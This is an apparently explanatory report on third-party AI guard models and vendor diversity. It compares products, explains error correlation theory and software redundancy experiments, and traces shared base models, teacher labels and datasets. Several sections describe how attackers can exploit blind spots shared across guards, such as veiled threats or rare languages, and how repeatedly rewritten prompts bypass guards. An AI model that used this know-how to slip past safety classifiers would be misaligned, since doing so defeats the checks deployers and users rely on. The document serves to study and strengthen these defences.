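# Third-Party Guard Models and Vendor Diversity in AI Safeguards

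## Guard models, hosted safety services and the case for mixing them

A guard model is an AI model that checks whether a piece of text is harmful. Companies that build products on large language models use guards to check the user's prompt before it reaches the model that answers it, the response before it reaches the user, or both. Some companies train their own guard, but many use one from another firm. They either download open weights and run the guard on their own machines, or use a hosted safety service over the internet, in which case they usually cannot inspect the model or its training data.

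A deployer (the company that offers the product to users) can also run guards from several providers at once. All the safeguards it runs are its stack, and a stack with guards from different providers has vendor diversity. People build such stacks in the hope that one guard will catch what another misses. Whether it does depends on how the guards fail.

### From a text to a decision

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the model card for the chip maker NVIDIA's current guard, includes two sample exchanges. In the first, a user attaches a picture of a place and asks how to steal money from there, and the assistant declines to help. The guard reads the prompt, picture and response together and returns three short lines, which label the prompt unsafe, the response safe and the category illegal activity. In the second, the assistant goes along with the request and describes a robbery.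 The guard then labels both the prompt and the response unsafe and adds fraud to the categories.

The deployer has to decide where to put the check. An input filter would have blocked the request outright, while an output filter would have let the refusal through because nothing in it is harmful. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for a guard that can filter inputs or outputs, states that input filtering stops harmful content early, whereas output filtering gives the main model a chance to answer a bad prompt well. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also increased refusals more.

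Behind the label there is usually a number. Most current guards are themselves language models, and a language model picks its next word by giving every candidate a raw score. The plainest account of what happens next is in *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a guard from the French company Mistral AI. The deployer sends the guard a text together with a yes-or-no question about it, for instance whether it promotes violence. The software then reads off only the raw scores for "yes" and "no", *z*(yes) and *z*(no), and turns them into one safety score between 0 and 1:

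*s* = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no)))

If *z*(yes) is 2 and *z*(no) is 1, *s* is about 0.73. The report uses a threshold of 0.5, so this text counts as a violation. A deployer who set the threshold at 0.8 would let the same text through.

Other makers differ in how they calculate scores and how they suggest using them. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* uses the probability of the first word of the guard's answer as the "unsafe" score, and Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes a guard that uses the probability of a "Yes". IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* says that content in a middle band of scores may need human review, and that the deployer should flag or restrict content that scores 0.8 or above. OpenAI returns a flag and a score for each harm category, and advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block.

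OpenAI's service can return an error instead of scores, and customers have to decide how their code will handle the message when that happens. The company Mozilla.ai wrote connecting software for OpenAI's open guard that rejects the text whenever it cannot find a verdict in the guard's output, according to its documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, which means letting the text through.

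### Misses and false alarms

A guard can miss harmful content by passing it as safe, or raise a false alarm by flagging harmless content. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 prompts, a little over half of which were harmful by the benchmark's labels. The table applies the published recall and precision of two of those guards to 1,000 prompts, 547 of them harmful.

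| Guard | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed (misses) | Harmless, flagged (false alarms) | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 459 | 88 | 208 | 245 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 136 | 411 | 33 | 420 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a guard flags. Qwen3Guard flagged 459 of 547, which is a recall of 84% and a miss rate (1 minus recall) of 16%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which for Qwen3Guard is 459 of 667, or 69%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 76%. For gpt-oss-safeguard, about four in five flags are correct, but recall is only 25%. Its F1 is 38% because a low score on either measure pulls F1 down.

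Much of the gap between such guards can come from where the cut-off between safe and unsafe is set. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. When they counted it as safe instead, the same model's recall dropped from 84% to 47% and its precision rose from 69% to 89%. Guards from two vendors can therefore disagree often despite having learned much the same thing, because their makers chose different cut-offs.

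A guard's measured performance depends as much on the test set as on the cut-off, so no single figure is a fixed property of the guard. About 85% of the prompts in this benchmark have labels based on scores from Perspective API, a Google toxicity service that is closing, so some of the apparent misses are disagreements with another classifier. On a different dataset, WildGuardMix, Mozilla.ai measured an F1 of 92% for gpt-oss-safeguard, against the 38% above. Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% on the English part of Meta's in-house test, which uses responses, and 33% in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, which uses prompts.

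Precision also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, includes a set of real chatbot prompts of which roughly 7% are toxic. If Qwen3Guard kept the error rates in the table on similar traffic, then out of 1,000 prompts it would catch 59 of the 70 harmful ones and also flag about 427 of the 930 harmless ones. Only about one flag in eight would be correct. Real traffic is probably easier to classify than the harmless prompts used to measure those error rates, but any guard's precision falls as harmful prompts become rarer, which is a concern for any plan to add more guards.

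### The products in late 2026

Most of the open guards come from firms that also make general language models. Mistral AI released Shieldstral, the newest of the well-known ones, on August 4, 2026. It argues in *Introducing Shieldstral* that no single list of harms suits every product, because a text that is fine in a cybersecurity tool may be harmful on a mental-health platform. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard that likewise judges text against a policy the deployer writes. IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for version 3.3. Its later Granite 4.2 release added language and speech models but no new guard. Qwen, the model group of the Chinese company Alibaba, offers its guard in two variants, one that judges complete texts and one that checks a response while the main model is still writing it. *WildGuard*, from the Allen Institute for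 AI, judges in one pass whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful.

In the table below, "B" stands for billions of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.

| Guard | Maker | Current version | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama Guard 4, 12B | Text and images, against 14 harm categories |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B and 27B | Text, for four types of harm; a separate ShieldGemma 2 judges images |
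| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7B | Prompts, responses and refusals |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 4.1, 8B | Built-in risks, or criteria the deployer writes |
| Nemotron Content Safety | NVIDIA | 3.5, 4B | Text and an image, against built-in categories or the deployer's policy |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen | 0.6B, 4B and 8B | Prompts and responses |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B and 120B | Text, against the deployer's policy |
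| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3B | Text and images, against the deployer's question |

Among the hosted services, OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and covers 13 categories. Seven of them, including sexual content involving minors and hate, work only on text. If a customer sends an image alone, the service returns a score of 0 for those seven, which a careless reader could mistake for a clean result. Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails and Google sells Model Armor, each as part of a larger cloud business. Mistral offers a hosted moderation service as well as its open guard model.

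### Why deployers buy guards, and why some buy several

OpenAI describes the usual way to train a guard from scratch as curating thousands of labelled examples of safe and unsafe text by hand, then retraining whenever the policy changes. A small firm will seldom want to do that when it can download a guard for free. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The guard also doesn't have to match the model it monitors. IBM designed Granite Guardian to run alongside any language model, open or proprietary.

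The reasons for using several guards are more varied. One is coverage. *Introducing any-guardrail*, an announcement by Mozilla.ai, points out that a single guard usually tries to defend against only a subset of harms. ShieldGemma, for example, covers four types of harm, while Llama Guard covers 14 categories. Another reason is cost. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find messages that touch on the subject at all, and a slower reasoning model then reviews those messages. Neither reason requires the guards to make different mistakes.

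The reason to run guards from different makers on the same harm is that one may catch what another misses. Future AGI's *guardrails module* documentation describes a commercial tool that lets a deployer run several makers' guards together and block a message if any, all or a majority of them flag it. The choice of rule can undo the benefit. With two guards, a strict majority requires both to flag a message, so a harmful one gets through if either misses it.

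Under the "any" rule, a harmful message gets through only when every guard misses it. Suppose two guards each miss 20 of 100 harmful prompts. If their misses are independent, about 4 prompts will get past both, but if they miss exactly the same prompts, all 20 will, and the second guard will catch nothing new. False alarms also add up. If each guard wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages and these errors are independent, together they will flag 19%. Each guard also adds time and expense to every request it screens.

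Software has made it easy to mix guards. With Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a developer can swap one guard for another by changing one name in the code. Its *Cookbook* includes instructions for Azure AI Content Safety, so the same interface also works with hosted services. The tool's reference page, *AnyGuardrail*, lists vendor among the properties by which a developer can sort the guards, but not base model or training data, which guards from different vendors can share. A developer can therefore request two vendors in a line of code, but has to research separately whether their guards share a base model or training data.

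### Three ways to fail together

Two guards can miss the same harmful inputs even when nobody is trying to fool them. For example, a user may write a threat indirectly, or in a language that neither guard handles well, and both guards pass it. The relevant figure is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that every guard in the stack misses. It cannot be calculated from the guards' separate miss rates alone, as the example of 4 and 20 prompts shows.

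Different guards can also fall to the same attack. An attacker can keep rewriting a prompt until it gets through, and Meta warns that such attacks may bypass Llama Guard 4. An attack transfers if an input made to fool one guard also fools another. Guards with a low joint miss rate on ordinary text could still share a weakness that an attacker can find, so a test on ordinary text cannot show whether attacks transfer between them.

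Two guards can also become unavailable or change at the same time, for reasons that have little to do with what they have learned. Microsoft's model catalogue offers Meta's Llama Guard 3, so a deployer could run that guard in Microsoft's cloud beside Azure AI Content Safety and have two vendors but one host. During an outage, a stack set to fail open lets harmful messages pass unchecked, while one set to fail closed denies service to harmless users. Changes are harder to notice than outages. OpenAI plans to upgrade the model behind its moderation endpoint continuously, and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

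No single figure measures how much independence a second vendor adds. For ordinary inputs, the measure is how far the joint miss rate falls below the miss rate of the better guard alone. For attacks, it is how many of the inputs that get past one guard also get past the other. For outages and changes, it is how many separate hosts and update schedules the vendors have between them.

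## Why separately built guards can miss the same inputs

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates of two guards that judge the same inputs, their joint miss rate is exactly

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the joint miss rate of two guards whose misses are independent. The rest of the formula corrects for overlap. φ is the error correlation, which is 0 if the guards' misses are independent, positive if they coincide more often than they would by chance, and negative if they coincide less often. The square root scales the correction and is the product of the standard deviations of the two guards' misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that the usual argument for stacking safeguards multiplies their miss rates, which assumes φ = 0.

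In the earlier example, two guards each miss 20 of 100 harmful prompts. If φ is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second guard then catches 8 of the 20 prompts the first one missed, compared with 16 if the misses were independent. A positive φ therefore shrinks the benefit of a second guard, but some benefit remains as long as that guard catches anything the first one missed.

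φ is harder to read when the miss rates differ, because it can then never reach 1. Suppose one guard misses 5% of harmful prompts and another misses 20%, including every prompt that the better guard misses. The weaker guard adds nothing, yet φ is only about 0.46. The identity also requires both guards to read the same text. If one safeguard rewrites the prompt before the next one sees it, multiplying and correcting their separate miss rates no longer gives the right answer.

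### Some inputs are harder than others

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In the 1970s, some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. They hoped that teams with no contact would make unrelated mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that working separately does not guarantee this.

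Their model gives each input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on *x*. For guards, it would be the share of all the guards that developers might train that would miss *x*. Building two guards separately then amounts to drawing two at random from that population. On any one input the two draws fail independently, so both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

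joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Unless every input is equally hard, two guards will both miss an input more often than independence predicts, even if their builders copied nothing from each other. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely and the same one always applies to both coins, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

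With guards the effect can be much larger. Suppose each guard misses with probability 0.02 on 90% of harmful inputs and with probability 0.6 on the other 10%, perhaps veiled threats. Each guard's overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 7.8%. If their misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 0.078², about 0.6%. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6², about 3.6%, which is six times as high, and φ is about 0.42. Nearly all the joint misses come from the harder 10% of inputs.

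Each additional guard of the same kind helps less than the one before. A third would lower the joint miss rate to about 2.2%, compared with 0.05% if the guards missed inputs independently. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000. A majority vote would need 17 versions to fail less than once in a billion runs, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

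Majority voting can even raise the miss rate. A typical guard is wrong more often than right on the hard tenth of inputs, so a majority of three misses about 65% of them. The three-guard vote's overall miss rate is 6.6%, hardly better than one guard's 7.8%. With more guards, the rate rises towards 10%, because the majority then misses practically every hard input. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases unlikely in well-made software, but they are easier to imagine for guards, whose miss rates are far higher.

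All of this describes an average over pairs of guards. Two particular guards from the same population may miss entirely different inputs, and only testing that pair will show whether they do.

### Guards that find different things hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that all versions come from one population. If teams work by different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

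joint miss rate = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, both will miss the same input less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the second guard in the example also has a hard tenth of inputs, but it doesn't overlap with the first guard's. Then 80% of inputs are easy for both guards, and the other 20% are hard for only one of them. The joint miss rate is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.27%, less than half the rate expected if the guards' misses were independent. The table compares this pairing with others that use the same first guard.

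| Second guard | Its own miss rate | φ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same tenth hard | 7.8% | 0.42 | 3.6% |
| Shares half of the hard tenth | 7.8% | 0.19 | 2.0% |
| Finds a different tenth hard | 7.8% | −0.05 | 0.27% |
| Misses half of everything, at random | 50% | 0 | 3.9% |

The aim, therefore, is to choose guards that tend to miss different inputs. But a low φ is not enough. In the last row, the second guard's misses are independent of the first's, and the pair still does worse than two good guards with the same blind spot. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, make the same point about choosing two development methods. Pairing the best method with a very different but weaker one can be worse than using the best one twice. They also report Littlewood and Miller's result for systems that work if any one version works. Other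 things being equal, it is best to use every available method and spread the versions over them as evenly as possible. This rule does not hold for majority votes, where mixing methods sometimes makes things worse.

The evidence that different methods produce a negative correlation is mixed. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived, and a positive one in data from separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. If the versions are equally reliable, the weaker claim that different methods lead to somewhat different difficulties, and so to fewer joint failures than one method used twice, seems safe enough.

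Two AI vendors may not count as two methods. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the Eckhardt–Lee model to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Ghanem argues that a different team or vendor no longer implies statistical independence when the models share training data or a common ancestor, but presents the claim that all three roles fail together as an untested hypothesis.

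### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of independence used human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, write the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

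Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some pairs were almost useless as backups for each other. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one joint failure. The pair's φ is about 0.59, the highest value possible given how often each program failed.

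The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attribute neither mistake to the specification. About half of all the faults they found appeared in two or more programs, and in their preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

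The experiment drew years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students. They objected that the student programmers had worked without a strict development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also cited a UCLA study with different results, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

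Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing. The UCLA specification was longer largely because it prescribed algorithms, which leaves less room for diversity. Their best point is that UCLA counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study reported no test of whether failures were independent. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities did test this, and also rejected independence.

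The critics argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs make the same error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. The critics' objection doesn't apply to guards that label text only as safe or unsafe, because two such guards that miss the same input always make the same error.

The use of students remained a weakness, which the other university experiments shared. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested, and never concluded that redundancy was useless. In their data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for majority votes of three. Littlewood and colleagues add that these are averages, and that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

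Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. They again found many common failures, and traced many of them to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Grouping the programs in threes and taking a vote cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 to 131, about a threefold reduction, compared with more than tenfold for the students' programs. This is a reason not to assume that different models and tools will bring more diversity than different people did, though one comparison can't show that AI-written programs generally share more failures.

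### When someone is looking for the overlap

The theory so far assumes that inputs arrive at random. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) extends it to systems under attack. Giving each of several servers its own password multiplies the work for an attacker who has to guess them, but adds almost none for one who finds a back door common to all the servers. The paper's main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins. The covariance equation applies to them unchanged, but attackers now control how often each kind of input arrives.

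In the worked example, an attacker who learns which tenth of inputs is hard will send only those. If two guards share that hard tenth, both miss 36% of the attacks, about ten times their joint miss rate on random inputs. If their hard tenths don't overlap, the attacker's best choice is an input that only one guard finds hard, and both miss just 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2%. Having different blind spots therefore cuts the joint miss rate by a factor of 30 against this attacker, compared with about 13 on random inputs.

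Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to pass the others. They distinguish this from keeping components apart, or making them differ in the hope that their flaws will differ. Buying guards from two vendors without knowing what each one misses is not tailored diversity. To choose well, a deployer needs miss rates by type of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that most published tests of intrusion detectors gave only averages. If at least one detector's miss rate is constant within each type, the deployer can find the correct joint miss rate by multiplying the two rates for each type and averaging the results, weighted by how common each type is. In the example, this gives 3.6%, while multiplying the overall averages gives 0.6%.

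Miss rates by input type also put an upper limit on the share of inputs that both guards miss, whatever their correlation, because two guards can't both miss more of any type than the better one misses alone. For the guards whose hardest tenth of inputs differs, the limit is 2%, well below the 7.8% that each misses alone. For the guards whose hardest tenth is the same, the limit is 7.8%, so these rates don't guarantee that a second guard helps.

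These limits hold only for the mix of inputs on which they are based. If one guard often misses veiled threats and the other often misses threats in a rare language, an attacker can write a veiled threat in that language. If each guard independently misses such a prompt with probability 0.6, both will miss it 36% of the time, which has the same effect as a shared blind spot.

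## Shared base models, teacher labels and datasets

Littlewood and Miller's result favours guards built by different methods, so a deployer who buys from two vendors needs to know how different their methods are. That depends partly on each guard's lineage, meaning the model it started as, the texts its maker trained it on, and the source of the labels on those texts. Most makers take an existing general language model, the base model, and train it further on examples marked safe or unsafe. Many of the examples come from public datasets, and many of the labels are teacher labels, which another AI model wrote instead of a person. Two firms that have never dealt with each other can therefore use the same base model, examples or teacher, and any of these could lead their guards to miss the same inputs.

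### Lineages of the main open guards

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards and listed the base model and training data of each. According to their list, eight start from Alibaba's Qwen models, six from Meta's Llama models and four from other families.

The makers' documents confirm most of the list but correct it in places. Wu and colleagues list 13,997 training items for the first Llama Guard, but Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, held back a quarter of these for evaluation, so the true figure is about 10,500. For Llama Guard 4, the list gives only "in-house data". In a model description that NVIDIA reproduces in its catalogue, Meta describes the training data as a blend of the data behind two Llama Guard 3 models, plus new material. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 partly on the English data of the first Llama Guard, so some of Llama Guard 4's examples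 probably date from 2023. The list also gives Qwen as the base model for the 8B version of PolyGuard, a guard from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) calls that version PolyGuard-Ministral, which suggests a base from Mistral AI.

The table below includes these corrections. It also draws on *ShieldGemma* (2024), *Granite Guardian* (2024), the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, and a second catalogue page, NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, which lists Llama Guard 4's labelling method as human.

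| Guard | Maker | Base model | Training data | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Meta | Llama 2 | Anthropic's prompts with responses from a Llama model, about 10,500 items | Meta's own expert staff |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout, cut down | Llama Guard 3's data and new material; amount undisclosed | People |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | Mostly text by Google's Gemini, some Anthropic data; 10,500 items | Three human raters per item |
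| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B | WildGuardTrain, 86,759 items, public | Mainly GPT-4 |
| Granite Guardian (2024) | IBM | Granite | Anthropic's prompts, other open data, synthetic text | Hired annotators and early versions of the guard |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 1.19 million items; source datasets undisclosed | People and a vote among Qwen models |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
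| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | Ministral 3B | 54.1 million samples, mostly from public datasets it does not name | The original datasets, filtered by an open model |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Carnegie Mellon and Allen Institute for AI | Qwen2.5 | PolyGuardMix, 1.91 million items | Partly WildGuardMix, through translation |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly | Astroware AI | Qwen3.5 | 1.06 million items from PolyGuardMix, plus corrections | PolyGuardMix, plus corrections |

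When a vendor doesn't disclose a guard's base model, teacher labels or datasets, a deployer should treat any overlap with other guards as unknown rather than assume there is none. For example, OpenAI says in its report that it trained gpt-oss-safeguard without additional biological and cybersecurity data, but not what data it used. The guard could therefore share much or none of its training data with others in the table.

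### What a guard inherits from its base model

A base model learns languages, slang and codes from an enormous amount of text before any guard training starts. Guard training is brief by comparison. Meta trained the first Llama Guard for 500 steps, about one pass through the data. Some makers use LoRA, a method that leaves the base model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes using it to train a Russian and English guard built on Qwen3. Mistral AI used it for Shieldstral after finding that retraining all the weights gave no clear improvement. If a base model can't read a dialect or a cipher, labelled examples in plain English will do little to teach it.

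Test results in OpenAI's report show this kind of inheritance. The company gave the same general-knowledge test, in 14 languages, to its open model gpt-oss-120b and to the guard it made from that model. At the highest reasoning setting, the base model scored 86% in Spanish and 62% in Yoruba. The guard scored 85% and 60%, so the guard training barely changed the gap. As OpenAI points out, the test doesn't directly measure moderation. But a guard that understands Yoruba poorly is unlikely to moderate Yoruba text well, and any other guard built on gpt-oss would start with the same weakness.

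Some guards from different companies are built on related base models. NVIDIA built NemoGuard 8B on Meta's Llama 3.1, so it is related to Llama Guard 3. WildGuard and Shieldstral both start from Mistral AI models, but they are less closely related because WildGuard uses a 7B model and Shieldstral a newer 3B one. Sharing a model family is weaker evidence of a common weakness than sharing the exact model, because a developer may change the training text and the architecture between generations.

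Further training can make guards built on the same base model perform quite differently. Qwen3Guard 8B and another Alibaba guard, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, both start from Qwen3 8B. When Wu and colleagues had them judge the reasoning that AI models write before they answer, Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 76% and YuFeng-XGuard 84%. Wu and colleagues suggest that YuFeng-XGuard's larger training set may explain the gap, but note that data quality and labelling may matter too. The scores don't show whether Qwen3Guard also misses the inputs that YuFeng-XGuard misses.

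### One dataset and its descendants

The longest chain of reuse begins with HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic published in 2022 for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. Meta, Google and IBM all took prompts from it and had people label them afresh. The new labels keep the companies from inheriting each other's labelling mistakes, but any kind of request that Anthropic's participants never thought of is missing from that part of all three companies' data.

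The Allen Institute for AI used some of the same prompts in WildGuardTrain, the training part of its WildGuardMix dataset. According to the counts in *WildGuard*, about 87% of the items are synthetic, 11% are prompts that people wrote for older datasets, and 2% come from real users. The older datasets include HH-RLHF and the prompts used for the first version of Aegis, a safety dataset from NVIDIA. WildGuardTrain therefore already overlapped with several other makers' data before anyone reused it.

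*GLiGuard* (2026) reuses WildGuardTrain's safety and refusal labels unchanged and describes them as human-annotated. According to WildGuard, GPT-4 labelled the synthetic responses, and people checked a sample of 500 items. The GLiGuard team then used GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, to sort the harmful items by type of harm and type of attack. A deployer who relied on the GLiGuard paper alone would think that most of the guard's training labels came from people, when many came from two OpenAI models.

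The PolyGuard team made PolyGuardMix, which covers 17 languages, partly by machine-translating WildGuardMix. The sizes of the matching test sets show the connection. WildGuard's has 1,725 pairs of prompts and responses, and PolyGuard's has 29,325 by Lenin and colleagues' count, exactly 17 times as many. When a label is wrong in the English original, translation repeats the mistake in every other language. People or models judged the translated examples only once, in English, so that part of the dataset provides less independent evidence than its 17 languages may suggest.

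Lenin and colleagues at the American company Astroware AI trained HaloGuard 2.0-Poly on PolyGuardMix. They then retrained it on further examples made from its errors and averaged the retrained model with the original. Such corrections can remove an inherited mistake if the developer notices it, but a mistake that is also present in the developer's tests will remain.

### Labels from the same teacher

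The WildGuard paper compares GPT-4's labels with the majority view of human annotators on 500 items. The two agreed on 92% of labels for whether prompts were harmful and 95% for whether responses were refusals, but only 82% for whether responses were harmful. Some of the remaining 18% are probably GPT-4's mistakes, and a guard trained on these labels learns them as correct answers. Not all are mistakes, since the annotators of the project's test set often disagreed among themselves about responses.

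A teacher's consistent mistakes are worse for a stack of guards than random ones. If annotators mislabel one veiled threat in ten at random, the other nine still teach the guard the right answer. But if a teacher model always labels a certain kind of veiled threat as a joke, every example of that kind has the wrong label, and every guard trained on those labels is taught the same mistake.

The test set may not expose such a mistake. People labelled WildGuard's test items, then the team ran GPT-4 on them and rechecked by hand the items where GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators. This is a sensible way to find slips, but it misses any item that the annotators and GPT-4 got wrong in the same way.

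A teacher can also influence which texts enter a dataset. To collect tricks for getting around safeguards, the WildGuard team used a method that first runs OpenAI's moderation service over real conversations to find harmful requests. GPT-4 then identifies the tricks in the flagged requests. A trick that reliably fooled the service therefore had little chance of entering the data. This matters if a deployer runs WildGuard behind OpenAI's free moderation endpoint to catch what the endpoint misses. WildGuard may generalise to other attacks, but its training data is poorly suited to this use because many of its attack examples come from requests that an earlier version of the service caught.

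Alibaba used its own models as teachers for Qwen3Guard. Several Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, voted on the labels, and the voted labels reached an F1 above 90% on a human-labelled set. Alibaba then used Qwen3-32B to correct remaining errors. Using Qwen teachers keeps the mistakes of OpenAI's models out of that part of the data, which is useful to someone who pairs Qwen3Guard with WildGuard. But models from one family are likely to make errors on many of the same inputs, and a vote can't correct errors they share.

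Two makers who use the same teacher may get different labels if they give it different instructions. *ReasoningShield* (2025), which presents a guard on a small Llama base, reports a test of this with Qwen2.5-72B. The model labelled texts with 89% accuracy under the project's full instructions, 82% under Llama Guard 3's prompt, and 68% when the team removed the steps for analysing the text. A shared teacher with different instructions is therefore a weaker link between two guards than a shared set of labels.

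### Pooled data and the filter's blind spots

A maker can also combine as many datasets as possible. Shieldstral is the largest example in the table. Of its 54.1 million training samples, 45.2 million (84%) come from open-source text, 4.4 million are synthetic text and 4.5 million involve images. The number of different texts is smaller, because Mistral AI paired the same text with several yes-or-no questions and repeated some samples in new wording. The company describes its sources by subject, such as hate speech or attempts to get around safeguards, and by the form of their labels, but it doesn't name the datasets. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of the same data was used to train WildGuard or NVIDIA's guards.

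Pooling datasets makes a guard less affected by gaps in any one of them. If several makers do this, their guards also become more alike, because they all draw on the same limited supply of public safety data. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes another guard trained on pooled public data, including ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts.

Public labels are often wrong, so pooled datasets need quality control. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 and attributed 19% to benchmark labels that were wrong under Astroware's own rules. Mistral AI classified the items in its pool with an open language model and removed those where the model's label differed from the dataset's. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to discard items whose labels and explanations didn't match, followed by manual checks of samples.

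Such a filter can cause the guard to miss the same kinds of harmful text that the filtering model misses. Suppose a dataset has 900 plainly harmful texts and 100 veiled threats. The annotators labelled all the plain ones correctly but marked 20 of the veiled threats as safe. The filtering model recognises 95% of the plain texts as harmful, but only 40% of the veiled threats, whichever label the annotators gave them.

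| Texts | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, labelled harmful | 900 | 855 |
| Veiled, labelled harmful | 80 | 32 |
| Veiled, wrongly labelled safe | 20 | 12 |

The filter removes 48 correctly labelled veiled threats because it classifies them as safe, which contradicts their labels. It also keeps 12 of the 20 mislabelled examples because it misclassifies them the same way the annotators did. The share of wrong labels among the veiled threats rises from 20% to 27%. The guard is now trained on fewer than half as many correctly labelled veiled threats, all of them ones that the filtering model already classified correctly.

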